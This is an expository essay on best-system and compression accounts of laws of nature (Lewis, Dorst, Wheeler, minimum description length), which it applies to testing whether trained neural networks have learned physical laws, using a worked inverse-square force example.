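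This concession makes it harder to answer Roberts. According to the Stanford entry, he had already set curve-fitting aside. Scientists who fit curves do weigh simplicity against fit, but they do so to find out what is true, whereas the systems Lewis compares are all true already. A cubic and 1/r² are rival claims about the force, so at most one can be exactly right, whereas Kepler's laws alone and Kepler's laws plus the planets' paths can both be right. Symbolic regression is therefore an example of scientists making a different trade-off from the one whose existence Roberts denied.

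### Laws for people inside the maze

Dorst changes the account in the way this reply requires. He asks why anyone should want Lewis's laws. In his example, you are lost in a large maze, and a stranger offers to sell you one of four pieces of information: the total number of left and right turns on the way out, or directions that depend on what is happening on the far side of the maze, on your distance from its centre, or on what you can see around you. Only the last would help you. Someone looking down on a drawing of the maze could also use the other two kinds of directions, and the total number of turns might satisfy a detached curiosity.

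In Dorst's view, Lewis's laws are efficient summaries for someone who can see the whole universe at once. Physicists are inside it and want to know what will happen next. He therefore defines the laws as the principles of the most predictively useful system, which he calls the best predictive system account. Simplicity still counts, but so do other virtues. The laws should tell us how things change, apply to many different situations, depend mainly on what is nearby in space and time, and stay the same from place to place. (He also changes which facts the system has to cover, from fundamental particles to things people can observe.)

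Dorst values wide application, so he has a reason to exclude the sentence about the planets lining up, which is of no use for any other solar system. His account also explains why governments would spend more than $13 billion on the search for the Higgs boson, which he thinks a taste for elegant summaries cannot explain. But it makes the laws depend partly on the needs of creatures like us. Dorst expects many readers to reject the account for this reason, as he once would have. He now regards the complaint as little more than "table-pounding".

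### Can a summary be discovered by experiment?

Dewar and Weatherall argue that no account in this family, including Dorst's, makes sense of how scientists discover laws. Much of physics consists of creating conditions that have never existed before and seeing what happens. In 1820, for instance, Hans Christian Ørsted found that an electric current turns a compass needle lying parallel to the wire. Earlier experimenters had placed the needle at right angles to the wire and seen nothing.

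To show the problem, they imagine a world with three kinds of particle, called rock, paper and scissor. Whenever rock meets paper, the paper absorbs the rock, and whenever paper meets scissor, the scissor absorbs the paper. Rock and scissor have never met. A physicist prepares to bring them together, but the world ends or she gives up science before she can. If laws only summarise what happens, it seems there was no law about rock and scissor for her to find.

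A Humean could reply that a single law might cover all three kinds of meeting, in which case the meetings that occurred settle what rock would do to scissor. Dewar and Weatherall answer that the experiment would then be a waste of money, since the existing facts already fix the law and a theorist could work it out more cheaply. Another difficulty is that if Lucy does run the experiment, her result becomes one of the facts that the law summarises, so she has helped to make the law she set out to discover.

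The charge that the experiment is a waste seems hasty, because scientists never know all the existing facts, and even a Humean may think an experiment is the best way to check a guess about them. Dewar and Weatherall's more serious complaint is that a Humean has no reason to expect the result in Lucy's laboratory to hold anywhere else. Bhogal reports that Beebee, replying to a similar worry, accepts that Humeans have a problem inferring the unobserved from the observed but thinks everyone else has it too. Her reply has some force, because a law that governs events would justify the inference only if we also had reason to believe that it governs the same way everywhere.

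A similar complaint applies to trained networks. Even the formula that best summarises a network's outputs over some range may not hold outside that range.

### Looking for a bend in a network

An examiner can turn the account into a test by treating the network's outputs as the facts and looking for their best summary. The examiner records the outputs at many inputs within the training range, then searches through formulas from simplest to most complex, keeping each one only if it fits the outputs better than every simpler formula. The network passes if some formula fits much better than the simpler ones and more complex formulas hardly improve on it. It fails if accuracy improves gradually with every added term.

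The force data provide an example of a bend. Suppose the search builds formulas only from numbers, the distance r and the four operations of arithmetic, and each use of one of these counts as one symbol. The formula 1/r², written as 1/(r × r), has five symbols. The typical gap is the root-mean-square difference between a formula's predictions and the measured forces.

| Number of symbols | Best formula | Typical gap from the readings |
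|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.204 |
| 3 | 0.75/r | 0.103 |
| 5 | 1/r² | 0.010 |
| 7 or more | various | very slightly below 0.010 |

The gap falls by a factor of ten at 1/r² and then stops falling, because only measurement error remains. A straight line takes five symbols, the same as 1/r², but its gap is 0.055. The cubic takes thirteen symbols and has a slightly larger gap than 1/r², so it isn't on the front.

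The lack of a bend in the curve of error against formula complexity is weak evidence that the network has learned no law. If the search leaves out division, for example, the best constant, straight line, quadratic and cubic miss the true force by about 0.204, 0.054, 0.012 and 0.0027. Each extra term cuts the error roughly fourfold, so no formula stands out. Udrescu and colleagues' program similarly failed to find a formula containing tanh, mainly because tanh was not on its list of functions and the longer equivalent took too long to find. Noise or poor training can also hide a formula.

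Finding a bend is easier to misread. Suppose the examiner does not know how the four models work and sees only their outputs between r = 1 and r = 2, with the source's mass fixed at 1. All four then have a sharp bend at 1/r². The best three-symbol formula misses each model's outputs by about 0.10, while 1/r² misses the table (Model A) by 0.010 and the cubic (Model B) by 0.0027, and matches Models C and D exactly. The table is a list of readings and the cubic has nothing to do with gravity, but both pass the test because they are close to a curve that 1/r² summarises well.

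The examiner could demand an exact match, which only Models C and D would achieve. But a network that had learned the inverse-square law would also be slightly off, since training on noisy data never gives exactly the right weights. A tolerance wide enough to pass that network may well pass the cubic too. Someone who thinks laws are only summaries might accept this result, because the best short summary of the cubic's outputs between 1 and 2 is 1/r². Anyone who wants to know whether the model itself is simple also has to count what it takes to describe the cubic's remaining errors, which are small only in comparison with the force.

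## How is the length of a network's summary measured?

A Pareto front does not determine how much accuracy to give up for simplicity, and Linnemann and Michels found every weighting of the two arbitrary. The principle of minimum description length sets the weighting by measuring both in bits. It adds the bits needed to state a model to the bits needed to state the data with the model's help, and selects the model with the smallest total. The cubic's small remaining errors, which the search for a bend ignored, add to the second term.

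### The shortest program

Some data have a short rule that regenerates them. Wheeler (2019), in *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws*, compares two strings of thirty digits:

010101010101010101010101010101

011010010110101111010101000101

The instruction "print 01 fifteen times" reproduces the first string, but the second seems to have no shorter description than a full copy. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string and then stops, counting any input the program needs. Switching between two programming languages changes this length by at most a fixed amount, however long the string is.

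Chibbaro and Vulpiani (2017), in *Compressibility, Laws of Nature, Initial Conditions and Complexity*, imagine sending messages to a friend on Mars. To send a table of logarithms, however long, they need only send a few rules for calculating it. Football results follow no such rule, so that message gets longer with every match.

Few strings have a program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten digits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand has such a program. Coin tosses are therefore very unlikely to produce data that compress well.

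No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The second program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would have printed a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. People can find shorter and shorter programs for a string, but in general they cannot prove that they have found the shortest.

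### A message in two parts

Minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, makes the problem manageable by searching a chosen family of models instead of all programs. Imagine a sender who has the 1,000 force readings and a receiver who has only the distances. The sender first transmits a model and then whatever the receiver needs to correct its predictions:

total length = L(model) + L(data given model)

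For the second term, each model has to give a probability to every possible reading. The most efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits for an outcome of probability p, so an outcome with a one-in-eight chance takes 3 bits and a nearly certain one takes almost none. In the force example, the natural choice is a bell curve centred on the predicted force, with the same standard deviation as the measurement error. Readings close to the prediction then take fewer bits to send than distant ones.

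The first term covers the form of the model and the values of its fitted constants. The error in a constant estimated from n readings shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so there is no point in stating the constant more precisely than that. If the possible values lie on a grid with spacing 1/√n, there are about √n of them, and picking one out takes log₂ √n = ½ log₂ n bits. Four times as much data justifies one more binary digit per constant. The formula leaves out a fixed amount that depends on the constant's possible range, so it tends to be too low for small data sets.

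Another way of sending the same data, called prequential coding, never transmits a model at all. The sender and receiver agree on a learning procedure in advance. The procedure predicts the first reading, the sender transmits that reading using the predicted probabilities, and both sides train on it before predicting the second. The total is

L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | y₁, ..., yᵢ₋₁)

where each term is the cost of one reading given all the earlier ones. A model with many constants predicts badly at first, and these early mistakes take the place of a separate charge for the constants. After i readings, uncertainty about d constants adds roughly d/(2i ln 2) bits to the cost of the next one. Summed over n readings, this comes to about (d/2) log₂ n, the same as in the two-part message.

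### The force example in bits

Suppose the experimenter records every force to the nearest 0.01. The readings run from about 0.25 to 1, which gives about 75 possible values, so each reading takes about log₂ 75 ≈ 6.2 bits. Model A, the table, therefore takes about 6,200 bits.

With Model C, the sender has to transmit only the measurement errors. Their standard deviation equals the recording step, and encoding them with a bell curve of that width takes about 2.1 bits per reading, or 2,100 bits in all. Suppose the formula is written with eight possible symbols (r, M, 1, the four operations of arithmetic, and a marker meaning "a fitted constant follows"), which take log₂ 8 = 3 bits each. The five symbols of 1/(r × r) then take 15 bits.

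Model B, the cubic, misses the true curve by a mean squared gap of 0.0000071. The extra cost of a gap g, when the errors have standard deviation σ, is g²/(2σ² ln 2) bits per reading. Over 1,000 readings this makes

1,000 × 0.0000071 / (2 × 0.0001 × 0.693) ≈ 51 bits

The cubic removes about 3 of these by fitting some of the random errors, which leaves a loss of about 50. Its four constants take ½ log₂ 1,000 ≈ 5 bits each, or 20 in total, and its thirteen symbols take 39 bits.

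| Model | Bits to state the model | Bits for the readings, given the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the table | 6,200 | 0 | 6,200 |
| B, the cubic | 59 | 2,150 | 2,209 |
| C, 1/r² | 15 | 2,100 | 2,115 |
| D, M/r² | 18 | 2,100 | 2,118 |

Models C and D have the same number of symbols, but a receiver who has only the distances also needs to know that M was 1 throughout, which takes another symbol, or 3 bits. Those bits don't shorten the description of the readings, because M never varied. If the receiver already had a column of masses, C and D would tie.

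The count also separates 1/r² from the degree-five polynomial, which a test on new readings usually could not do. The polynomial fits the recorded readings about 4 bits better, but its six constants take 30 bits and its longer formula takes another 48. Under the Akaike criterion, the polynomial beat 1/r² in about one set of data in sixteen. With 5 bits per constant, it would do so in about one in four million, even without counting symbols.

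Counting in bits also determines how to trade simplicity against accuracy. Halving the typical error saves one bit per reading. Replacing 0.75/r with 1/r² cuts the error tenfold and saves roughly 3,300 bits, while adding two symbols to the formula. The tradeoff depends on the amount of data, because the sender states the model once but benefits from its accuracy at every reading. With enough readings, any real improvement in accuracy justifies a longer formula. The principle's priorities are therefore close to those Woodward found in Newton and Einstein, with accuracy in place of strength.

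### Why a short code is evidence

Earlier, a run of n cases without a failure bounded a network's failure rate at 3/n, provided nobody had chosen the network for its score on those cases. A code fixed in advance removes that condition. If no codeword is the beginning of another, the sum of 2^−L over all models, where L is a model's length in bits, cannot exceed 1. So an examiner who accepts a 5% risk of being wrong can divide it among the models, giving each a share of 0.05 × 2^−L. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to that share gives

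p ≈ (3 + 0.69L)/n

Suppose the experimenter chose the 1,000 distances at random, and every reading fell within 0.05 of a model's prediction. The bound on the model's failure rate is then about 1.3% for the 15-bit formula 1/r², 4.4% for the 59-bit cubic, and over 100% for the table, so the table's perfect record on its own readings guarantees nothing about new ones. The bound can also account for training fifty networks and reporting the one that passed. Naming one network out of fifty takes log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits, which raises the bound for 300 test cases from 1% to about 2.3%.

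### Laws as algorithms

According to Wheeler's algorithmic theory of laws, something is a law of nature if and only if it is an algorithm in the best possible compression of all the data about the universe. The idea goes back to the physicist Ernst Mach, who described laws as economical substitutes for long lists of facts. Solomonoff, Chaitin and others later expressed it in computational terms. The theory resembles Lewis's, but it treats laws as rules rather than true statements. Wheeler thinks both Humeans and their opponents can accept it, since they can agree about which data there are to compress.

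The total length of a description does not quite measure how much law it contains. In *Simplicity, Language-Dependency and the Best System Account of Laws*, Wheeler (2016) reports an example from the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, in which the shortest description of a text typed by monkeys is longer than that of an equally long work of Shakespeare. Gell-Mann therefore counted only the length of the description of a thing's regularities, which he called its effective complexity. For the force readings, this would be the 15 bits of the formula, excluding the 2,100 bits of measurement error.

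The philosopher James McAllister denies that laws compress data. His example is the formula Johann Balmer found in 1884 for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. It matched Balmer's data to within one part in 40,000. McAllister finds this impressive but says the formula does not compress the data, because it does not reproduce them exactly. Twardy, Gardner and Dowe reply that scientists can transmit a law and then the deviations from it, as in the two-part message. A formula accurate to one part in 40,000 saves the sender from transmitting about the first fifteen binary digits of each wavelength.

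McAllister answers that if the universe contains infinitely many data, the list of deviations is infinite too, so the law does not shorten the description of the data. Wheeler responds that nobody has established that the universe is infinite. A better answer may be that the number of bits saved per reading does not depend on how many readings there are. The formula 1/r² reduces the bits needed for each reading from 6.2 to 2.1, even if there are infinitely many readings.

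### Exceptions as compression artefacts

Hardly any law in physics textbooks fits real objects exactly. According to Galileo's law of the pendulum, the time of a swing depends only on the pendulum's length and the strength of gravity. But real pendulums are slowed by friction and air resistance, and wide swings take longer than narrow ones. A swing that reaches 20 degrees from the vertical takes about 0.8% longer than a very small one. Lewis required laws to be true, so he could not count the pendulum law as a law in its current form.

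Wheeler (2017), in *Humeanism and Exceptions in the Fundamental Laws of Physics*, explains exceptions to laws using the distinction between lossless and lossy compression, which David Braddon-Mitchell had already applied to laws in 2001. After lossless compression, the original data can be recovered exactly. Lossy compression, such as the JPEG format for photographs, discards some information to make the file smaller, so the recovered picture shows blocks and smears that were not in the scene. Wheeler treats the exceptions to an idealised law as artefacts of the same kind. A physicist who works out the strength of gravity from a pendulum's swing gets a slightly wrong answer because the model leaves out friction at the pivot.

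If a law is a lossy compression, how much loss may it have? A user chooses the quality of a JPEG to suit human eyes, and the choice of laws might likewise seem to depend on human interests. Wheeler partly agrees, but adds that it also depends on the conditions of the case. The ideal gas law is good enough for gas at the Sun's surface, but in the cold of deep space the forces between molecules matter more, and van der Waals's longer equation does better. Wheeler also distinguishes the many compressions that can serve as laws *for* a phenomenon from the best one, which is the law *of* it.

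The two-part message removes some of the need to choose how much error to accept. The formula 1/r² alone is a 15-bit lossy compression of the force readings. Adding the 2,100 bits of corrections makes it lossless. Every error then adds to the total length, so an examiner comparing whole messages doesn't have to decide how much error is acceptable. Someone who wants to use a law without its corrections still has to make that decision.

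### Chaos and quantum randomness

Some systems appear to resist compression altogether. Chibbaro and Vulpiani discuss a rule called the Bernoulli shift, which doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole part:

xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ mod 1

In binary notation, each step moves the point one place to the right and deletes the digit in front of it. A small difference between two starting values therefore doubles at every step. The rule is short, but predicting the value after T steps requires T more binary digits of the starting value. For almost every starting value, no short program generates those digits.

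Even so, the law shortens the description a good deal. Listing 1,000 successive values to the nearest 0.01 takes about 6,600 bits, or 6.6 bits each. Stating the rule and enough digits of the starting value takes about 1,010 bits and a few symbols. Nearly all of those bits specify the starting value, which needs one more bit for each step. Chibbaro and Vulpiani therefore correct the physicist Paul Davies, who had written that chaotic systems cannot be compressed. The laws of such systems are compressible, although their outputs usually are not.

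Wheeler's own reply to chaos uses Stephen Wolfram's cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on or off according to their neighbours. One of them, Rule 30, starts from a single lit cell and produces a pattern that mixes order and randomness. Small, fairly simple structures recur in the pattern but interact in complicated ways, so Wheeler expects data from one part of it to be hard to compress. Someone who could see the whole pattern could describe it in one sentence. Wheeler suggests that the universe may be like this. If so, laws that look lossy from the inside would be exact from the outside.

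The reply depends on the initial state being simple. Rule 30 starts from one lit cell, but a universe that began in a typical, patternless state would need a very long description of that state. Wheeler's theory allows for this, since he puts no limit on how much unstructured data the best compression contains. But then only the algorithms have to be short, and the world as a whole may be barely compressible.

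Quantum mechanics poses a similar problem if, as the Copenhagen interpretation holds, the outcomes of measurements are not fixed in advance. Wheeler thinks physicists could then use laws about probabilities, which he expects to be lossy, or might find hidden variables that determine the outcomes. But a probabilistic law followed by a list of the outcomes loses no information, and the law shortens the list whenever the outcomes are not equally likely. If one of two outcomes has a probability of 10%, recording which occurred takes 0.47 bits on average instead of 1.

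Chibbaro and Vulpiani still deny that science is only compression, partly because of a limit on learning from data alone. Discovering a rule of motion from a record of past states requires a past state close to the present one. If six quantities describe the system and "close" means within 1% of the range of each, a near repetition takes on the order of 100⁶, or a trillion, observations. They think physicists avoid this problem by using theory, such as knowledge of which quantities matter and on what scale.

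### Why counting weights overstates a network's length

Computers commonly store a weight in 32 bits, so the 151 weights of the small network of fifty tanh units take 4,832 bits. Adding the 2,100 bits of measurement error gives a total of more than 6,900 bits, which is longer than the table of readings. By this count, a network that predicts the force almost perfectly would not have compressed the readings at all.

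The count is too high partly because it uses 32 bits for each weight, when 1,000 readings justify only 5. At 5 bits each, the weights take 755 bits. Many of these bits only distinguish between sets of weights that give the same function. Swapping two of the fifty units leaves every output unchanged, as does reversing the signs of all three weights in one unit, since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). The same function can therefore be written with 50! × 2⁵⁰ different sets of weights, and specifying one of them wastes about 264 bits. Some weights may also have no effect. If v₁ is zero, the first unit contributes nothing, whatever a₁ and b₁ are.

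Engineers can shorten a network by quantising it (rounding its weights to a few allowed values) or pruning it (deleting weights that matter little), and then check how much the loss rises. If the loss rises only a little, the size of the shortened network is an upper limit on the original network's length, but a large rise may only mean that the method was poor.

Prequential coding does not encode the weights. Blier and Ollivier (2018) used it to compress data and network together, and argued that the total code length must include the description of the trained network, because a receiver who repeats the training ends up with the same weights. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used this argument to measure the network alone, by subtracting the code length of the same data under the fully trained network from the prequential length. They call the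 difference the prequential regret. They prove that on average it is at least the description length of the trained weights, if the network fits its training data well without memorising it outright. Nobody can check that condition directly for a real network.

They tested the measure by training 540 image-recognition networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures, with varying depth, batch size and other settings. Each network learned from 40 blocks of growing size and predicted every block before training on it. The regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap, the amount by which a network does worse on new pictures than on its training pictures. An earlier measure of how much information the weights hold about the training data reached only 0.25. In rank correlation, the advantage over the best rival measures was smaller, 0.88 against 0.85.

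On 99 networks trained on the harder CIFAR-100, the correlation was again above 0.9, though three badly undertrained networks had a negative regret, which cannot be a length. The high correlation is less surprising than it looks, because the regret consists largely of errors on pictures the network had not yet seen, and the generalisation gap measures the same kind of error.

### Flat directions and the local learning coefficient

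A weight that can change without affecting the loss needs no bits. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, make this exact with singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematics of models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. Their starting point is the volume V(ε) of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

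V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient. With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the allowed region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is just w₁², the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. A larger region takes fewer bits to locate, and Urdshals and colleagues prove that the length of the model's description grows as λ log n, where n is the amount of data. If the loss depends on all d weights as it does in the first example, λ is d/2, which gives the familiar ½ log₂ n bits per weight. Networks have a lower λ because they have flat directions, along which changing the weights barely changes the loss. The proof assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the source of the data exactly, which is unlikely for a language model.

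Nobody can calculate λ for a large network, so researchers estimate a local version, the local learning coefficient. They randomly disturb the trained weights while pulling them back towards their trained values, and measure how much the loss rises on average. In the simplest case, each weight that affects the loss adds ½ to the estimate and the others add nothing.

Urdshals and colleagues compared this estimate with quantisation in Pythia, a public family of language models, using models with up to 6.9 billion weights at many stages of training. For each stage they found the coarsest rounding of the weights that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Over a large part of training, the precision needed increased linearly with the estimated coefficient, with an R² of 0.98.

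The two measures agree even though they are computed in largely different ways, which is some reason to trust both. But both rise during training, which may explain part of the agreement. The tolerance is also generous, since on the usual scale a rise of 0.5 means that the model gives the correct next piece of text about 40% less probability on average. The researchers report similar results for other tolerances, but they warn that the estimates are sensitive to the procedure's settings and probably differ from the true values.

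### Training for a short description

A network can also be trained to minimise description length. Ordinary training minimises only the second term of the two-part message, the length of the data given the network. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) adds the first term, the information content of the network itself. Engineers more often discourage complexity by penalising large weights or the number of non-zero weights. The paper points out that a network could store a whole body of text in the digits of one weight, which a count of weights would miss. If a network stored the table of force readings in a single 6,200-bit weight, it would be almost perfectly simple by a count of non-zero weights, but not by a count of bits.

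An ideal objective would reward a network for finding any regularity in the data. According to *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), practical methods, which round weights or restrict them to simpler forms, still fall short of that ideal. The paper develops a theory of objectives that would approach it as the amount of data grows, for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Formulas are easier to handle than networks. Exhaustive symbolic regression, the subject of the 2025 paper on formula search mentioned earlier, tries every formula up to a set complexity and ranks them by description length, much as the table of the four force models does on a small scale.

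### The test, and what a short code leaves out

To apply the test to a network, an examiner fixes a code in advance and measures the total length of the data when encoded with the network's help, either prequentially or by sending compressed weights and then corrections. The examiner also measures the length of the same data encoded as a plain table and with the best short formula available. A network that has only stored its examples will compress the data no better than the table does, while one that has found the law should come close to the formula.

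Differences in bits matter more than ratios here because measurement error makes up most of every total. The cubic's message is only about 4% longer than that of 1/r², but the 94 extra bits are very strong evidence against the cubic. More data make such a gap easier to interpret. Because the cubic has slightly the wrong shape, its message grows by another 50 bits relative to that of 1/r² with every further 1,000 readings. For a model of the right shape with constants to fit, the gap grows by only half a bit per constant each time the data double.

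Scoring by length penalizes some models that no measurement contradicts. A formula that gives a force of 1/r² up to a distance of 2 and a force of 7 beyond needs extra symbols for the second clause, so it scores worse than the plain formula. Prequential scoring does not penalize a network for making the same predictions, because its outputs beyond the training range never enter the total.

A coincidence that holds throughout the data shortens the message, just as a law does. In Kang and colleagues' videos of red balls and blue squares, a receiver who knows an object's colour does not need to be told its shape. If the two kinds are equally common, this saves one bit per video. A good compressor should use this coincidence, as their network in effect did.

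The principle also gives a model no credit for covering cases that nobody measured. Every measurement here used a source of mass 1, so the formula for that mass alone takes 3 fewer bits than M/r², which covers every mass. If the experimenter had varied M evenly between 1 and 2, the narrower formula would have needed about 5,000 more bits than M/r².

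## Does the verdict depend on the language used and the facts counted?

The bit totals for the force example depend on the choice of eight symbols for writing formulas and 1,000 readings to encode. The best system account requires the same kinds of choices, because a system's simplicity depends on the language it is written in, and how well it summarizes the facts depends on which facts are counted.

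### One word for everything

Lewis himself raised the difficulty about language in 1983, and Wheeler sets out his argument. For any system S, however complicated, we can invent a predicate (a word for a property), F, that applies to everything in any possible world where S is true and to nothing in any other world. "Everything is F" is then true in exactly the worlds where S is true. If a system's strength depends on which possible worlds it rules out, this single short axiom is as strong as S. If S is the complete list of truths about our world, "everything is F" implies every true regularity, so all of them become laws, including the limit on the size of gold spheres.

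One might object that "everything is F" gives scientists no information about atoms or planets. David Armstrong replied that this objection assumes atoms and planets are the right things to ask about, which a defender of F could deny.

Lewis's remedy was to restrict the vocabulary. On his view a property is a set of actual and possible things, so every grouping of them is a property. He held that a few of these, the perfectly natural properties, mark real divisions in the world. Mass and charge are the usual examples. The axioms of a candidate system may use only words for perfectly natural properties, which excludes F. Demarest and Wilhelm (2026) note in *Three Ontological Options for the Laws of the Best System* that philosophers who write about the account often add this restriction.

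Requiring laws to be stated in natural terms makes them hard to know. Wheeler retells van Fraassen's story of scientists who have found the best system written in natural terms. A newcomer offers them a simpler and more informative system that sorts things into different kinds. The scientists would surely adopt it, and no observation could show them that they had given up the true laws. Urbaniak and Leuridan (2018), in *Challenging Lewis's challenge to the best system account of lawhood*, argue that Lewis's problem is less dangerous than it looks and that a defender of the account can meet it without natural properties.

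### Grue emeralds and bent distances

Nelson Goodman had found a similar problem in reasoning from past cases to new ones. *Is the Best System Account of laws of nature really compatible with scientific practice?* (Bielińska, 2026) applies his example to the best system account. The example uses two invented colour words, "grue" and "bleen". A thing is grue if someone observes it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody observes it by then and it is blue. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. Every emerald observed before the date fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two sentences imply different colours for emeralds not observed by then.

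Which words need a date in their definitions depends on the language you start with. "Grue" looks like a trick to us because we define it with a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" with the same date, as "observed before the date and grue, or otherwise bleen". Bielińska concludes that there is no known way to justify preferring one language to the other.

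The same trick works on the force example. The bent distance s equals r up to r = 2, and 2r − 2 beyond it. The formulas 1/r² and 1/s² agree on all 1,000 readings, but at r = 5 the first gives a force of 1/25 and the second 1/64. A language with a symbol for r needs an extra clause to state 1/s², and the reverse is true of a language with a symbol for s instead. A bit count's penalty for strange behaviour outside the data therefore depends on which distance has its own symbol.

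### Laws relative to a vocabulary

Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender responded in 2009 by abandoning the search for a privileged language. On their "better best system" account, one first chooses a vocabulary of basic kinds, then compares the systems written in it. The regularities in the best system are laws relative to that vocabulary. "Everything is F" is a law relative to F, but scientists do not care about F. Relative to mass, charge and spin, the best system might contain Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. Scientists can revise part of their vocabulary while relying on the rest.

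This version also allows for laws outside fundamental physics. Such laws can seem to require a conspiracy among particles, which would all have to move in ways that keep, say, an economic regularity true. Callender and Cohen (2010) apply their account to this worry in *Special Sciences, Conspiracy and the Better Best System Account of Lawhood*.

Wheeler objects that the account does not explain how scientists choose between theories that divide the world differently. Cohen and Callender answer that rival theories usually share some vocabulary. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre and those who put the Sun there could both ask which system best summarised the observed positions of the planets. Wheeler replies that each side wants to summarise its own description of the heavens. This reply seems too pessimistic about astronomy, because both sides had to predict where a planet would appear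 in the sky. The objection is stronger where rivals share less, as in Bielińska's example of quantum mechanics, where the pilot-wave theory includes particles that the Everettian theory does not.

### What the invariance theorem can do

Wheeler's own solution starts from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string. If K₁(S) and K₂(S) are the complexities of a string S in two programming languages, then

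|K₁(S) − K₂(S)| ≤ c

for some constant c that does not depend on S. The proof is short. To run a program from the other language, a computer needs only that program and a translator, so the cost of switching is at most the translator's length. This is the invariance theorem. For very long strings, c is a tiny part of the total, and the choice of language seems not to matter.

Wheeler recognizes that this does not solve the problem of F. A language could have a single symbol that means "print the entire history of the world". The theorem still holds for this language, but c is then about as long as the history's shortest description in an ordinary language. In a finite universe, c can be arbitrarily large.

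Wheeler therefore uses translators in another way. Suppose scientist A has a theory of her data, and scientist B has a rival theory in another language. A adds the length of B's theory to the length of a program that translates it into her language. If the total is shorter than her own theory, B's theory is better by her own standards. Nobody can write a translator for F, and Wheeler thinks this is why nobody takes F seriously.

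B's theory and the translator together form a program in A's language, so they cannot be shorter than the shortest program in that language for the same data. Even if someone wrote a translator for F, the theory stated with F plus the translator would be no shorter than the best description in ordinary terms. The method can lead A to a better theory by the standards of her own language, but it gives her no reason to prefer that language to B's.

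### A constant of 300 bits

The force example shows when the constant matters. For 1,000 readings, 1/r² takes 94 fewer bits than the cubic. If the language had no symbol for division, using 1/r² would first require spelling out a procedure for dividing. Suppose that took 300 bits, a figure chosen only for illustration. The cubic needs only addition and multiplication, so its length would hardly change, and it would be shorter than 1/r² by about 200 bits.

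More readings reverse the result. The cubic loses about 51 bits to 1/r² with every 1,000 additional readings, so the two are tied at about 5,000 readings. With a million readings, 1/r² leads by more than 51,000 bits in either language.

This example favors the theorem because the cubic approximates the true curve fairly poorly. Given enough data, a polynomial of degree five comes within about 0.0001 of the curve on average, and it would beat 1/r² until there were about two million readings. Polynomials of higher degree would do so for even longer. The amount of data needed to overcome a bad choice of language depends on how well that language can approximate the law.

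### The language of a network

A neural network has a language too, in which the basic expression is the tanh unit. No network of these units computes 1/r² exactly, even for distances between 1 and 2. If two functions this smooth agree throughout that range, they must also agree all the way down towards zero, but a network's output is finite at r = 0, where 1/r² is infinite. The same argument applies to formulas built from +, × and sin, though with division allowed the law takes only five symbols. Similarly, sin(r) takes two symbols in a language that has sin, but no finite number of tanh units reproduces it, because their sum settles towards a constant at large distances while sin(r) keeps oscillating.

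One network's learned function can be simpler than another's when both are written as formulas, but more complex when both are written as weights. So there is no definite answer to how simple a learned function is until the examiner chooses a language for describing it.

The choice of variables can matter just as much. Suppose an examiner searches for a formula that fits a network's outputs and uses only the input, constants, addition and multiplication. If the input is the distance r, no formula stands out, as in the earlier search without division. If the input is u = 1/r, the formula u × u fits almost perfectly with three symbols. The same network, with the same outputs, therefore fails the test in the first search and passes it in the second.

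Programs for symbolic regression leave the choice of functions and variables to the user. Linnemann and Michels mention the possibility of a stronger method that would propose the variables itself. Until one exists, an examiner should fix the functions and variables before looking at the network, and check whether the verdict stays the same under a few other reasonable choices.

### The training data, the kind of system, or the world

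Lewis's best system summarises everything that ever happens, but a network is trained on only a sample of it. So an examiner who asks whether a network has found the best summary has to decide whether that means a summary of the training data, of the kind of system those data came from, or of the whole world.

Kepler's ellipses show how much the verdict depends on the language used and the facts counted. Suppose the training data give one planet's distance from the Sun at 1,000 different angles. An ellipse describes them with three constants, for its size, elongation and orientation. A description from Newton's laws needs four: the planet's starting distance, its speed towards or away from the Sun, its speed around the Sun, and the strength of the Sun's pull. It also needs symbols for the law of force and the law of motion. Both descriptions leave the same errors, because a planet subject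 only to the pull of a fixed sun moves in an exact ellipse. At 5 bits per constant, the ellipse gives the shorter message.

Newton's laws summarize the world better than Kepler's ellipses do. They also cover falling bodies on Earth, which is why Wheeler calls them more fundamental than Kepler's laws. And they account for the small departures from the ellipses that arise because the planets pull on one another.

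The middle standard, the kind of system sampled, can favour either side. If the kind is "one planet going round one star", it again favours the ellipse. If the kind is "bodies that attract one another", it includes a planet moving between two stars, which generally does not follow an ellipse. The data do not determine which description of the kind is right, so the verdict again depends on the language used.

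Each standard suits a different question. Measuring a network against the training data shows how well it learned from what it saw, but also gives it credit for learning coincidences in the sample, such as that everything red is a ball. Measuring it against the world is unfair to any network, since no amount of data about planets would reveal the laws of electricity. Newton's laws would fail this test too, because general relativity is more accurate. The kind of system seems the best standard for judging whether a network has learned the law behind its data, provided the examiner states the limits of that kind before the test. A network that settles on the ellipse has made no mistake if its data fit the ellipse and Newton's laws equally well, but it has made one if it was trained on many systems of several bodies, where Newton's laws fit better.

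### Laws that work for parts of the world

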